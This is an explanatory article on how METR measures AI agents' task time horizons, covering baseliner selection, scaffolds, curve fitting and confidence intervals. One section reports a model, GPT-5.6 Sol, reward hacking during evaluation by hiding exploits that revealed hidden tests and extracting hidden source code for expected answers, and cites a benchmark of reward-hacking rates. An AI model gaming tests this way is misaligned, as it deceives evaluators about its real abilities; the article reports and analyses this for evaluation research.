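Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. In METR's formula, success depends only on the ratio of the horizon to the task length. If every task length is underestimated by 40%, so is every horizon, and the doubling time stays the same. METR also found, for the 2025 paper, that adding random error to the baselines had minimal impact on the results. According to the January note, the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so even an error that grew with length would not change the doubling time much.

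METR may have had its strongest baseliners attempt the hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look too short relative to the easy ones. If so, progress has been faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not check this with the public data and has asked METR for more data.

In TH1.1, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is about 6.5 doublings. If the long tasks take twice as long as recorded, the horizon rose by about 7.5 doublings in the same period, and the doubling time was roughly 13% shorter.

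The same mistake affects estimates of recent progress much more than it affects the long-run trend. The time horizon doubled only 2.4 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) and Opus 4.5 (320 minutes), so one doubling more or less would change the estimated rate of progress during 2025 by about 40%. The January note credits this concern to Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR. Since most of the longer tasks have no baselines, a systematic error in their lengths could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated that year.

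### Who the baseliners are

Some critics object to METR's choice of people to time. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, an essay for the news site Transformer, argues that METR based its results on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". He adds that METR has been less open about this problem than about how unrealistic its tasks are.

METR's contractors are not a random sample of programmers. METR says most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. If they are faster than typical professionals, the recorded task lengths and the resulting horizons are too short for typical professionals. According to the January note, the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still.

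METR itself thinks its times probably overstate, rather than understate, how long an expert would need in an ordinary job. Its contractors start out knowing little about a task's background, while a programmer at work usually knows the project already. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer.

Witkin's objection is a good reason not to read "two hours" as the time human professionals need in general. It is weaker against the growth trend, because if baseliners are too fast or too slow by the same factor on every task, the doubling time doesn't change. But METR reports that the people who attempted software tasks had more experience than those who attempted machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. Less experienced people would make a cybersecurity task look longer than a software task of equal size. On RE-Bench, where METR fixes the length at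 eight hours, they would lower the human score that an agent has to match. Subject and length are already partly confounded in the suite, and these differences in experience add to the problem.

The size of the sample matters less than its makeup. With about four attempts per task, individual differences partly average out, and the 14% widening that ErnestScribbler found is a fair measure of what remains. Long tasks are the exception, because most of them have no sample at all.

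### Running the agents

Repeating an agent's attempt at a task costs far less than repeating a person's. METR first tries a new model on a small development set, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. The scaffold options include ReAct and Triframe, which work with models from different developers, and the companies' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. METR then runs the model on a separate, larger test set. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory take a day, but METR needs at least one or two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repairs and people have to review suspicious runs.

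Six runs per task leave little random error. Suppose that a third of the 31 long tasks give mixed results, as they did for GPT-5 near its horizon, and that the agent has an even chance of succeeding in each run of those tasks. Luck would typically change the number of long tasks solved by about two-thirds of a task.

The limits on each run can introduce a bias that repeating the run doesn't remove. METR stops a run when it reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Long tasks generally need more of both, so a limit that is too tight would cause failures mainly on long tasks and make the model seem unable to do them. These failures look the same in the results as failures from a real lack of ability, so METR checks separately whether the model had enough tokens.

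Faults in the tasks are common. When METR revised TH1, it removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, together nearly a third of the suite. These tasks generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that made reward hacking easy. Confusing descriptions make capable agents fail, loopholes let incapable ones pass, and scoring errors can do either, so fixing the tasks could raise or lower a model's estimated horizon.

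Even a few faulty tasks would ruin estimates of time horizons at high success rates. The January note gives the example of a benchmark on which broken or unfair tasks limit every model's success rate to 98%. An evaluator would then estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. Such faults affect the 50% horizon much less, which is one advantage of using it.

### Changing the test system

In January 2026, METR also switched the software that runs its tests from Vivaria, which it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To see what difference this made, METR tested five models on the TH1 tasks in both.

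| Model | Horizon in Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon in Inspect (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria in METR's task-by-task comparison. METR concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, and that Vivaria's happened to suit them slightly better. Only three tasks showed a significant difference, and METR found no systematic pattern among the outliers.

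Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third, although its scores in the two systems did not differ significantly. Evidently, the same model can have horizons that far apart on the same tasks without a detectable change in performance, so a gap of a third between two models deserves little attention unless other evidence supports it.

Vivaria and Inspect gave similar horizons on the enlarged suite. GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes in Vivaria and 5 in Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119. METR attributes most of the revisions in TH1.1 to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and a relatively small share to the switch to Inspect.

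### Reward hacking and the case of GPT-5.6 Sol

Some agents pass a task without doing it, which is called reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs before changing any scores. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended on how METR treated these runs.

METR (2026) evaluated Sol on TH1.1 before the model's release in June. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the ReAct scaffold. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave details of the expected answer. METR published the findings under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve the text.

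METR calculated the horizon in three ways. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reported the results.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
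| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

All three estimates use the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. The Decoder noted that only five of TH1.1's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so very little data constrains the curve at those lengths.

An invented example shows how a few tasks can have this effect. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, and that all 31 long tasks take exactly ten hours. The success rates at one hour and ten hours determine a logistic curve. In the first row of the table, the evaluator counts all cheating as failure, and in the later rows rescores some of the long tasks as successes.

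| Long tasks solved, out of 31 | Success at ten hours | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 52% | 11 hours |
| 18 | 58% | 20 hours |
| 20 | 65% | 57 hours |
| 21 | 68% | 142 hours |
| 22 | 71% | 653 hours |

Rescoring the first two tasks adds nine hours to the horizon, and rescoring the last one adds more than 500. As the agent's success rate on ten-hour tasks approaches its 80% rate on one-hour tasks, the curve becomes nearly flat and reaches 50% only at very long task lengths. METR's actual fit uses tasks of many lengths and would give different numbers, but it is similarly sensitive when a model fails few of the long tasks.

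Each of METR's three ways of handling cheating has a drawback. Counting it as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out assumes that, without cheating, they would have gone about as well as the rest. If Sol cheated mostly when it was stuck, leaving them out removes failures and inflates the horizon. Buntz reported that excluding these runs also removed the data for several long tasks, which helps explain an upper bound of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

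METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The figure from the standard rule is still the most defensible, since that rule at least never gives a model credit for using a hidden answer key. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so even the 11.3-hour figure partly reflects how METR prompted Sol.

Some newer models seem to cheat much less. In December 2026, TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* described a reward-hacking benchmark of 25 scenarios from the security startup Gray Swan. The reward-hacking rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but above 10% for several other companies' models. Rates in scenarios built to study cheating may not carry over to METR's tasks. If they did, a 4.1% rate would mean about eight disputed runs among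 the 186 on TH1.1's long tasks, a little more than one task's worth. In the invented example, one more solved task lengthens the horizon from 11 hours to about 15. At a 15% rate, the disputed runs would amount to almost five tasks, enough to lengthen the example's horizon to around 100 hours.

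## Fitting the curve when few tasks are too hard for the model

A strong model's estimated horizon depends on which curve the evaluator fits to its scores, even when nobody disputes the scores. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a horizon of about 12 hours, near the top of TH1.1's range of task lengths. Few long tasks constrain its curve, so its results on much shorter tasks help determine where the curve crosses 50%.

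### How a better record gives a shorter horizon

METR tested this in its March 2026 analysis by changing every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and changing nothing else. These changes only improved the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

This happens because logistic regression heavily penalizes a curve for failures it predicted were very unlikely. The penalty for a failure is −ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted success rate. That is 2.3 if the curve predicted 90%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. A curve that is steep around 12 hours predicts almost certain success on tasks of a few minutes, but models occasionally fail such tasks. The curve has only two parameters, so it can reduce the penalty for those failures only by becoming shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer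 task length.

The best-fitting curve satisfies two equations, summed over tasks:

Σ w(S − p) = 0 and Σ w(S − p) ln t = 0

Here S is the agent's success rate on a task and w is the task's weight. The first equation makes the predicted successes add up to the observed ones. Together, the two equations make the average log task length the same for predicted and observed successes. Turning failures on short tasks into successes lowers the observed average, so the curve has to become steeper, with a larger share of its predicted successes on short tasks.

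In an invented example, an agent attempts equal numbers of tasks at three lengths. The last two columns show what happens if it stops failing the shortest tasks.

| | Observed | Fitted | Observed, no short failures | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 90% | 91% | 100% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 78% | 80% | 86% |
| 10 hours | 55% | 56% | 55% | 52% |
| Slope | – | 0.45 | – | 0.74 |
| 50% horizon | – | 17 hours | – | 11 hours |
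| 80% horizon | – | 47 minutes | – | 1 hour 44 minutes |

The agent does equally well on ten-hour tasks in both cases. Both curves are still above 50% at that length, so both horizons are extrapolations, and the shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

For Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. The two curves cross at roughly five hours. At 16 hours, the original curve predicts 46% success and the steeper one 37%, although the model's results on long tasks did not change.

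So a quarter of the 12-hour estimate depended on failures at tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. Probably few of the failed tasks were SWAA tasks, since METR found that leaving out SWAA changes horizons by less than 10%. Other models' 50% horizons did not fall substantially in the same test, probably because those models were further from solving the suite's hardest tasks.

### The penalty term METR corrected in March 2026

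Until March 3, 2026, a mistake in METR's software made all the curves too shallow. The software included regularization, a penalty that statisticians use to keep parameters from taking extreme values when data are scarce. Instead of maximizing the log-likelihood alone, it maximized

10 × log-likelihood − β²

where the log-likelihood measures how probable the curve makes the results. The second term penalized steep slopes.

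Flattening a curve without changing its total number of predicted successes rotates it around a point somewhere in the middle of the data. This moves the 50% horizon away from that point, so it gets longer for strong models, whose horizons lie to the right, and shorter for weak models, whose horizons lie to the left. METR found that the penalty had changed 50% horizons in this way and had also shortened 80% horizons in general.

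The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It had less effect on the 50% horizons of earlier models but more on their 80% horizons. The software still contains the penalty, but the multiplier is now 100,000 instead of 10, so the penalty has no practical effect. METR's estimates of 289 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 date from before the correction and are probably somewhat too high.

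The mistake also made progress look slightly faster than it was, because it lowered the early horizon estimates and raised the late ones. A 20% cut to the latest horizon removes about a third of a doubling. That is around 5% of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, but a much larger share of the growth between two successive models.

### Other curves for the same results

After finding the mistake, METR considered whether regularization might still be useful. It could make sense to pull each model's slope towards the average, though there was no good reason to pull slopes towards zero. Predictions for unseen tasks kept improving as METR strengthened the pull towards the average. In the limiting case, all models share a single slope, leaving only the horizon to estimate for each model.

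METR tried about ten other approaches. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, which allows for a small chance of failure on even the easiest task. METR loosely based this reliability ceiling on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Another uses a Cauchy curve, which has much thicker tails. Where the logistic curve predicts 99.9% success, a Cauchy curve with the same parameters predicts about 95%. A third fits the logistic curve by minimizing squared errors, so a single failure adds at most 1 to the total error.

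METR published Opus 4.6's horizons for several of these curves after correcting them for noise in the task lengths. Undoing that correction gives these approximate values:

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope for each model | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes |
| Logistic, one slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes |

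The ceiling makes little difference, perhaps because it is so high. A failure on a task with a predicted 99.5% chance of success still adds 5.3 to the log loss. Sharing the slope across models makes more difference because all the models' results then determine it, so a few careless failures by one model barely change it.

Across all the methods, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The alternative methods mostly shortened the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 35%, and often lengthened their 80% horizons, by up to 100%. Most other models' horizons were less sensitive to the choice of method.

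Some of METR's methods assume no shape for the curve. The simplest averages the success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. Tasks much shorter than the length in question don't distort these estimates, but the methods can't extrapolate. If a model solves more than half of the longest tasks, they give no 50% horizon. This happened in some of METR's simulations with added noise, where a local regression for Opus 4.6 never fell to 50%.

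METR compared the methods by how well they predicted held-out results. For each model and task family, it fitted the curve without that model's runs on that family, then predicted those runs. Leaving out the whole family matters because the model's results on similar tasks would otherwise make the prediction too easy. The logistic curve with a shared slope had the smallest error on both of METR's measures. Several other methods, including the Weibull curve, the local regression and the logistic with separate slopes, had larger errors that were close to one another.

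This is a good reason to prefer 8.4 hours to 12 for Opus 4.6, but it isn't decisive, because most of the predictions in the test were for tasks shorter than 8 hours and none were for tasks longer than 30 hours. A shared slope also forces every model's 80% horizon to be the same fraction of its 50% horizon, here about a fifth, so it can't show that one model is unusually reliable on short tasks or unusually good at long ones.

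In January, a METR author wrote that a flexible curve constrained to fall with task length would be better than the logistic, especially for 80% horizons. He gave several reasons for not using one, including that the suite had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. METR also wanted a method that was easy to understand, and reproducing its results already took about 300,000 logistic fits.

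### Can theory choose the curve?

Choosing among curves would be easier if one of them described how agents fail. The Weibull curve looks promising because it comes from survival analysis. It assumes an agent can fail at any point in a task, and its shape shows whether the risk of failure per minute rises or falls as the task goes on. Some analysts fitted it to METR's results and concluded that the risk falls.

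Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve cannot support the conclusion that risk falls during each task. If the risk per minute is constant within every task but higher in some tasks than in others, nearly all the successes at long lengths come from the low-risk tasks. Average success then declines more and more slowly, just as it would if the risk fell during each task. Any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less, including Opus 4.6's at about 0.6, is consistent with constant risk and also with rising risk.

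Repeated runs of the same task give more information, because they show how often two runs both succeed. Zhao's analysis of the TH1 data suggests that the risk does not fall on average for five leading models, but it relies on assumptions that can't be verified from the data. On TH1.1, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

The choice of curve may matter little when the horizon lies well within the suite's range of task lengths. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared a logistic curve with exponential decay, which assumes a constant risk of failure throughout a task, on mathematical programming problems. The two curves ranked models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude.

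### Separating difficulty from length

METR's curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. Item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, instead estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, applied it to METR's data and found that difficulty for models rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, but with a wide scatter.

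The scatter matters most for the 80% horizon. At a length where a model has an 80% chance on a task of typical difficulty, an unusually hard task can lower that chance to almost zero, but an unusually easy one can raise it only to 100%. The average success rate at that length is therefore below 80%, and the model averages 80% only at a shorter length. For one recent model, Moss estimated an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty but only 5 minutes for the average over all tasks. METR's estimate was 42 minutes.

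According to a METR researcher and a statistician who works with METR, METR's method estimates something closer to the average horizon than to the horizon for a typical task, because METR fits its curve to the results on all tasks of each length, including hard ones. Moss had first described it as the horizon for a typical task, and conceded that this was wrong. The statistician had built a model similar to Moss's and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. He suspected that Moss's model treats errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Since careful analysts disagree this much, an 80% horizon is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

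Nguyen and Fithian asked whether the relationship between length and difficulty is a straight line at all. They used the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and the results of 26 AI systems, up to Claude Mythos in May 2026. Their first model replaces the logarithm of task length with a flexible function f:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Each AI system has its own ability α, but they all share β and f. The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which can rise at different rates at different task lengths but never fall. METR had also tried splines, but it fitted a separate one to each AI system, which left too little data for each curve. With a shared spline, data from all 26 systems help determine the shape.

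Their second model adds a separate difficulty for every task and task family. It also allows for repeated runs tending to agree. If success depended only on task length and runs were otherwise independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one AI system on one task would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%.

In both models, a task's difficulty for AI systems barely rises as the time it takes people goes from 2 to 30 minutes, but rises almost in a straight line outside that range. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

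A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds only a tenth of a unit. If a model with a one-hour horizon improves by one unit, its horizon doubles to two hours. If a model with a two-minute horizon improves by the same amount, the first 0.4 units take it to 30 minutes and the rest takes it to about 46 minutes, a 23-fold increase. Between 2 and 30 minutes, small errors in measured ability also become large errors in the estimated horizon.

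The flat stretch mainly affects GPT-4-era models, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of them, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. Increases in horizon between these models, or from one of them to a 2025 model, are a poor guide to how much ability improved. Comparisons among models with horizons above 30 minutes are more reliable, since equal ratios between their horizons correspond to roughly equal gains in ability.

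The evidence for the flat stretch is fairly good. Both of Nguyen and Fithian's models predicted unseen task families better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The cause of the flat stretch is less clear, because Nguyen and Fithian take the human times as given. It could be an odd mix of tasks at these lengths instead of anything general about three-minute and 25-minute tasks.

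For the strongest AI systems, the spline, the item-response model and the shared-slope logistic nearly coincide. This agreement supports the straight line between 30 minutes and the top of the suite. It does not settle whether Opus 4.6's horizon is 8 hours or 12 hours, because all three methods use the same slope for every system, and the 12-hour estimate came from fitting a separate slope to each. It also doesn't show what happens on tasks longer than those in the suite, where difficulty might flatten again or rise more steeply.

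### Does a horizon add anything to accuracy?

In *How to game the METR plot*, Goel argued that time horizons may contain little information beyond overall accuracy, the share of runs that succeed. He calculated each model's horizon from its accuracy on HCAST and the distribution of task lengths, with the slope fixed at 0.7, without using which tasks the model had solved. The horizons still followed the familiar exponential trend. This method gives two models with the same accuracy the same horizon, even if one solves the short tasks and fails the long ones while the other does the reverse.

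Goel was right about the arithmetic. With a fixed slope, only the first of the two fitting equations is left, and it requires the predicted successes to add up to the observed ones. Two models that attempt the same tasks and have the same weighted success rate therefore get the same horizon. The same is true of the shared-slope curve that did best in METR's comparison, once the slope is set.

A reader commenting on the post pointed out a simple way to convert accuracy into a horizon. If tasks are evenly spread across doublings of length, a model's horizon is roughly the length below which the share of tasks equals the model's accuracy. TH1 spans nearly 17 doublings, so each extra percentage point of accuracy lengthens the horizon by about a sixth of a doubling, or 12%. Another reader quoted accuracies of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Opus 4.5. By this rule, Opus 4.5's horizon should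 be about 2.8 times o3's and 1.8 times GPT-5's. METR's published horizons gave ratios of about 3 and 2.

Two reanalyses found an exponential trend without using the logistic curve, contrary to Goel's further suggestion that the trend follows almost automatically from the curve. A METR employee, speaking personally, replaced the logistic with a straight line, which he called silly, and still got an exponential trend, though with very wide error bars for some models. Another reader used only the results near each task length to find where success was statistically indistinguishable from 50%, and got a similar trend with somewhat wider intervals. Goel replied that he was now inclined to think the logistic fit did not matter.

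The METR employee attributed the trend to three facts about the data. Task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, models' accuracy has risen at a roughly steady rate, and models consistently do worse on longer tasks. METR chose the task lengths when it built the suite, but the other two facts could have turned out differently. If accuracy had stopped rising for a year, the horizon would have too.

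More fundamentally, the second reader doubted that the best models had become three times as capable in 2025. He noted that the year's results show a tripling when expressed as time horizons, but a chart of accuracy would show a gain of about 10 points from a year of enormous investment. One of the METR paper's authors replied that a doubled horizon need not feel like a doubling, because a user steps in half as often but takes longer each time, with more code to understand. The author guessed that the user's work might get only about 1.2 times faster.

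A time horizon, which is measured in human working time, depends less on the mix of tasks than accuracy does. If METR added 50 tasks of 100 hours to TH1.1 and a model with 75% accuracy failed all of them, its accuracy would drop to 62%. Its horizon would change much less, because the curve already predicts failure on most tasks of that length.

The conversion works only where longer tasks are harder for models. METR cites SWE-Lancer, a benchmark on which OpenAI found no correlation between how much a task paid and how often a model succeeded, although pay should roughly track an engineer's hours. Horizons could still be calculated from accuracy on such a benchmark, but they would mean little. Goel's method can't detect this problem because it doesn't use data on which tasks the model solved.

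Nguyen and Fithian reached a similar conclusion in a different way. After rescaling, the abilities α from their item-response model matched METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996, more closely than their own horizons did. They suggest that METR's chart may in effect show general ability on the suite, labeled in hours. Such a measure is nearly as good as a time horizon for ranking models or following progress over years, but less useful for judging what a model can do with a task of a given length.

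### How far the choice of curve matters

These problems have little effect on the long-run trend. If GPT-4's horizon is 3.5 minutes, Opus 4.6 is 7.7 doublings ahead with a 12-hour horizon and 7.2 doublings ahead with an 8.4-hour horizon, a difference of about 7% in the growth rate. Moss's item-response model gives a doubling time of 4.3 months on the TH1.1 data, close to METR's estimate for the same period, even though its 80% horizons are far from METR's.

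The data are much weaker evidence on whether growth is speeding up. Moss fitted four growth curves, including a steady exponential and one that accelerates, and found that they matched the results about equally well. The average forecast for reaching a one-month horizon at 50% success ranged from November 2027 with the accelerating curve to September 2028 with the exponential, while the curve that levels off almost never reached that horizon.

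The horizon estimate for a single strong model is the least certain. Opus 4.6's published horizon is a little over twice the last figure METR gave for Opus 4.5 before the correction, and the choice of curve alone can change the Opus 4.6 figure by a factor of 1.5. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1.

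## Confidence intervals, and how many long tasks would narrow them

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that readers see this interval only if they hover over the model's dot on METR's chart. The interval mainly reflects luck in which tasks the suite contains. Its width depends on how many tasks lie near the model's horizon and beyond it, so we can estimate how many more tasks METR would need to narrow it.

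### How METR computes an interval

The ideal way to measure this luck would be to build many suites of the same kind, test the model on each and see how much its horizon varied. That would be too expensive, so METR uses a bootstrap, which imitates new suites by drawing at random from the existing one.

METR's software first draws 79 families at random from the 79 task families in TH1.1, putting each one back after drawing it. Some families come up two or three times, and on average 37% don't come up at all. The software then draws tasks within each drawn family in the same way, and runs within each drawn task. It recomputes the family weights, refits the curve and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The 95% interval is the range of horizons left after discarding the lowest 250 and the highest 250.

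Families come first because results within a family are correlated. If the software drew every task separately, the interval would be too narrow.

METR has published slightly different intervals for Claude Opus 4.5's original estimate of 289 minutes: 109 to 1,225 minutes, 110 to 1,268 and 104 to 1,285. The differences probably arose because each calculation used new random draws, and they don't matter when the upper end is more than four times the estimate. In METR's January note, the author wrote that he had no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

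### Why the upper side is longer

The table shows intervals METR listed in January 2026 and the Opus 4.6 interval Lee reported in April. The last two columns give the factor between the estimate and each end of the interval.

| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Factor down | Factor up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1 | 56 minutes | 28 to 94 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| o3 | TH1 | 94 minutes | 48 to 165 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
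| GPT-5 | TH1 | 138 minutes | 68 to 281 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 289 minutes | 110 to 1,268 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 2.4 | 5.5 |

For the weaker models, the upper and lower sides of the confidence interval are about equal. The upper side grows as a model's horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks. The additional long tasks in TH1.1 lowered the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Opus 4.6's upper side was longer than any before it.

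A strong model fails few tasks, and some resamples leave out several of those failures. With so few failures left on long tasks, the fitted curve flattens and reaches 50% at a much longer task length. Leaving out several successes on long tasks has a milder effect, because the model's results on shorter tasks keep the horizon from falling far.

The invented agent from the discussion of reward hacking shows how lopsided a confidence interval can be. It solved 80% of one-hour tasks and 16 of 31 ten-hour tasks, which gave it a horizon of 11 hours. If the agent either always or never solves each ten-hour task, 95% of resamples would contain roughly 11 to 21 solved tasks. The horizon is 5 hours with 11 solved, about half the original estimate, and about 140 hours with 21 solved, almost 13 times the original.

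Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might move Opus 4.6's estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. He remembered the estimate as about 14.5 hours, which was probably the figure before METR's March correction.

The data also support the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval better than the upper end. The suite has many tasks near the lower end, at around 5 hours, but none longer than 30 hours, and resampling can't create any. The upper end of 66 hours therefore depends on the shape of the logistic curve at task lengths where METR has never tested the model.

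### Why more runs help little

More runs per task barely narrow the interval. The measured success rate on n tasks of similar length, with r runs each, has a variance of

(V + W/r) / n

V is the variance between tasks in the agent's chance of success, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Running each task more times reduces only the uncertainty due to W, while adding tasks reduces the uncertainty due to both.

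Near its horizon, GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If its chance of solving each task in the last group was 50%, the variance between tasks (V) is 0.167 and the average variance between runs of the same task (W) is 0.083. Going from six runs per task to twelve would reduce the standard error by 2%, and even unlimited runs would reduce it by only 4%. Doubling the number of tasks would reduce it by 29%.

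Nguyen and Fithian's item-response model accounts for agreement between runs of the same task by giving each run less weight when the task has many runs.

### A rough estimate of the number of tasks needed

METR has not published a formula for how many long tasks it would need. The following calculation is a rough approximation for illustration, not METR's method. It assumes a fixed slope β and n independent tasks, all close to the horizon, each of which the agent either always or never solves.

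The share of tasks solved then has a standard error of 0.5/√n. At the horizon, the success curve has a gradient of β/4, so a small increase in ln h raises the predicted success rate by β/4 times as much. Dividing the standard error by this gradient gives

standard error of ln h ≈ 2 / (β√n)

For β = 0.6 (about the slope of Opus 4.6) and n = 14 (the number of long tasks in TH1), the standard error is 0.89, or a factor of about 2.4. The 95% interval therefore extends a factor of about 5.7 in each direction. The table gives the factor for other numbers of tasks and for a steeper slope, closer to those of earlier models.

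| Tasks near the horizon | 95% factor each way, β = 0.6 | 95% factor each way, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| 31 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 89 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 260 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Narrowing the confidence interval takes many long tasks because the error falls only with the square root of the number of tasks. A shallow slope means even more are needed, since a small change in the success rate then corresponds to a large change in task length.

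With so few tasks, each one noticeably affects the estimate. Suppose all 14 tasks take eight hours and the agent solves seven, so its horizon is eight hours. Solving eight would raise the horizon to about 13 hours (1.6 times as long), and solving nine would raise it to about 21 hours (2.7 times as long). This supports Goel's warning in *How to game the METR plot* against drawing large inferences from "just 14 samples", the tasks of one to four hours.

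Two of the assumptions are wrong, with opposite effects on the number of tasks needed. Agents pass some tasks on some runs and fail them on others. With GPT-5's pattern of mixed results and six runs per task, narrowing the interval to a factor of 2 would take about 64 tasks instead of 89. But real tasks aren't fully independent, which raises the number needed.

### Why the full fit moves less

METR's actual intervals are narrower than the table's approximation. Opus 4.5's interval extended a factor of 3.4 each way on TH1 and 2.1 on TH1.1 (averaging the two sides on a logarithmic scale), while the approximation gives 5.7 and 3.2 for β = 0.6. The difference arises because METR fits the curve to tasks of all lengths, so results on two-hour tasks also help determine where the curve crosses 50% for an agent with a five-hour horizon.

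For a suite with m tasks in every doubling of length, extending far beyond the horizon in both directions, the same reasoning gives

standard error of ln h ≈ √(ln 2 / (βm))

With ten tasks per doubling, the 95% interval extends by a factor of 1.9 in each direction for β = 0.6 and 1.7 for β = 0.87. These widths are close to those of the intervals METR published for models up to GPT-5. One extra success lengthens the estimated horizon by 7% instead of 60%.

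A strong model loses much of this benefit. At a slope of 0.6, predicted success falls from 90% at 1/39 of the horizon to 10% at 39 times the horizon. For a 12-hour horizon, that range runs from about 18 minutes to about 470 hours, or nearly three months of full-time work. Half of the useful range lies above the horizon, where TH1.1 covers only lengths up to 30 hours. Results on the shorter tasks then have to determine both the horizon and the slope, and an error in the slope shifts the horizon estimate.

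The square-root rule predicts the effect of enlarging the suite fairly well. Going from 14 long tasks to 31 should have narrowed Opus 4.5's interval by a third on a logarithmic scale, and it narrowed by 40%. By the same rule, reducing the interval from a factor of 2.1 in each direction to 1.5 would take about three times as many long tasks, or roughly 100 tasks of 8 hours or more.

According to Lee, METR pays human programmers at least $50 an hour. If the 69 additional tasks averaged 16 hours and each needed three successful baselines, the successful attempts would take about 3,300 hours and cost at least $166,000. That excludes failed attempts, building the tasks, and the extra tasks needed below 8 hours. A larger problem is that the calculation is for a model with a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 passed that level within months.

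### What the interval leaves out

The confidence interval includes the uncertainty from sampling task families, tasks and runs. Its calculation assumes that the logistic curve and the human times are correct, so it leaves out the uncertainty in both.

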